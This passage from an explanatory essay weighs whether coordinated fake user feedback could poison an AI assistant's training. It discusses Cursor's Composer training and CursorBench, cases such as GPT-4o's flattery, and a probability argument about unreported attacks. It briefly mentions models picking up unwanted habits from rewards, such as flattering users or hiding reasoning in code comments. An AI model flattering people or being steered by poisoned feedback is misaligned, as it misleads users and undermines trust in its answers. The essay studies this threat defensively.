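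Most of Composer's training doesn't depend on live users. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main reinforcement learning for that version ran in simulated coding sessions, with rewards for correct, concise code and penalties for undesirable behaviour. Staff watched for anything unexpected there too. At one point the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used the terminal almost exclusively.

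The tests that a new version must pass include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. A typical task has a vague request of about 390 characters and requires changing 181 lines of code. Outsiders cannot add tasks to CursorBench, so fake users who corrupt the training data cannot also corrupt the test. It should reveal a general decline in quality but might miss a narrow bias.

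### Whether anyone has attacked an assistant this way

None of these cases is a confirmed attack in which outsiders used coordinated feedback to change what an AI assistant told other people. OpenAI and Cursor describe models that learned unwanted behavior from honest feedback, and neither mentions fake accounts. The users who attacked Tay mostly told it what to say. The nearest confirmed attempts to manipulate current assistants are the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, which do not change the training data. The unconfirmed vote rigging on a chatbot leaderboard was aimed at a ranking. An attack on some other assistant could still be documented in a company's private records or in a threat report.

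An attack could easily escape public notice. The methods then in use had missed the votes that Ramachandran and colleagues studied, so a provider relying on them could have honestly reported that it knew of few such accounts. Microsoft's accusations became public because it went to court, and the Gmail attempts because a Google employee chose to describe them. A company that blocks an attack on its assistant may see no benefit in announcing it, particularly if attackers could learn from the announcement what the company can detect. Bursztein advises giving attackers as little information as possible when they probe a system.

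How much silence tells us depends on how likely an attack would be to come to light. Let $p$ be the probability we would give to an attack having happened before considering the lack of reports, and $q$ the chance that the public would have heard about it. If nobody has reported one, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a deployed system has been attacked. If one in five attacks would become publicly known, the absence of any report lowers that chance only to 44%. If nine in ten would, it lowers the chance to 9%.

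The value of $q$ is probably much higher for some attacks than for others. If fake users had made a major assistant noticeably ruder or less accurate on every subject, millions of people would have noticed, as they noticed the flattery in GPT-4o, and the provider would have had to explain the change. The absence of such reports is therefore fairly good evidence that no attack of this kind has succeeded. It is much weaker evidence about narrow attacks on obscure topics, and almost no evidence about failed attempts, because people outside the company can't see which votes the provider discards.

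The first public evidence of attacks on assistants might come from attackers rather than providers. The markets for fake orders and fake reviews operate fairly openly, and Bursztein shows a black-market post about using Google to harm a competitor. Anyone who sold votes on assistants' answers to many customers would also have to advertise. Researchers who watch those markets could learn that votes are being sold even if no AI company mentions it, but they would miss a business that opened 25 accounts itself to promote its own product.
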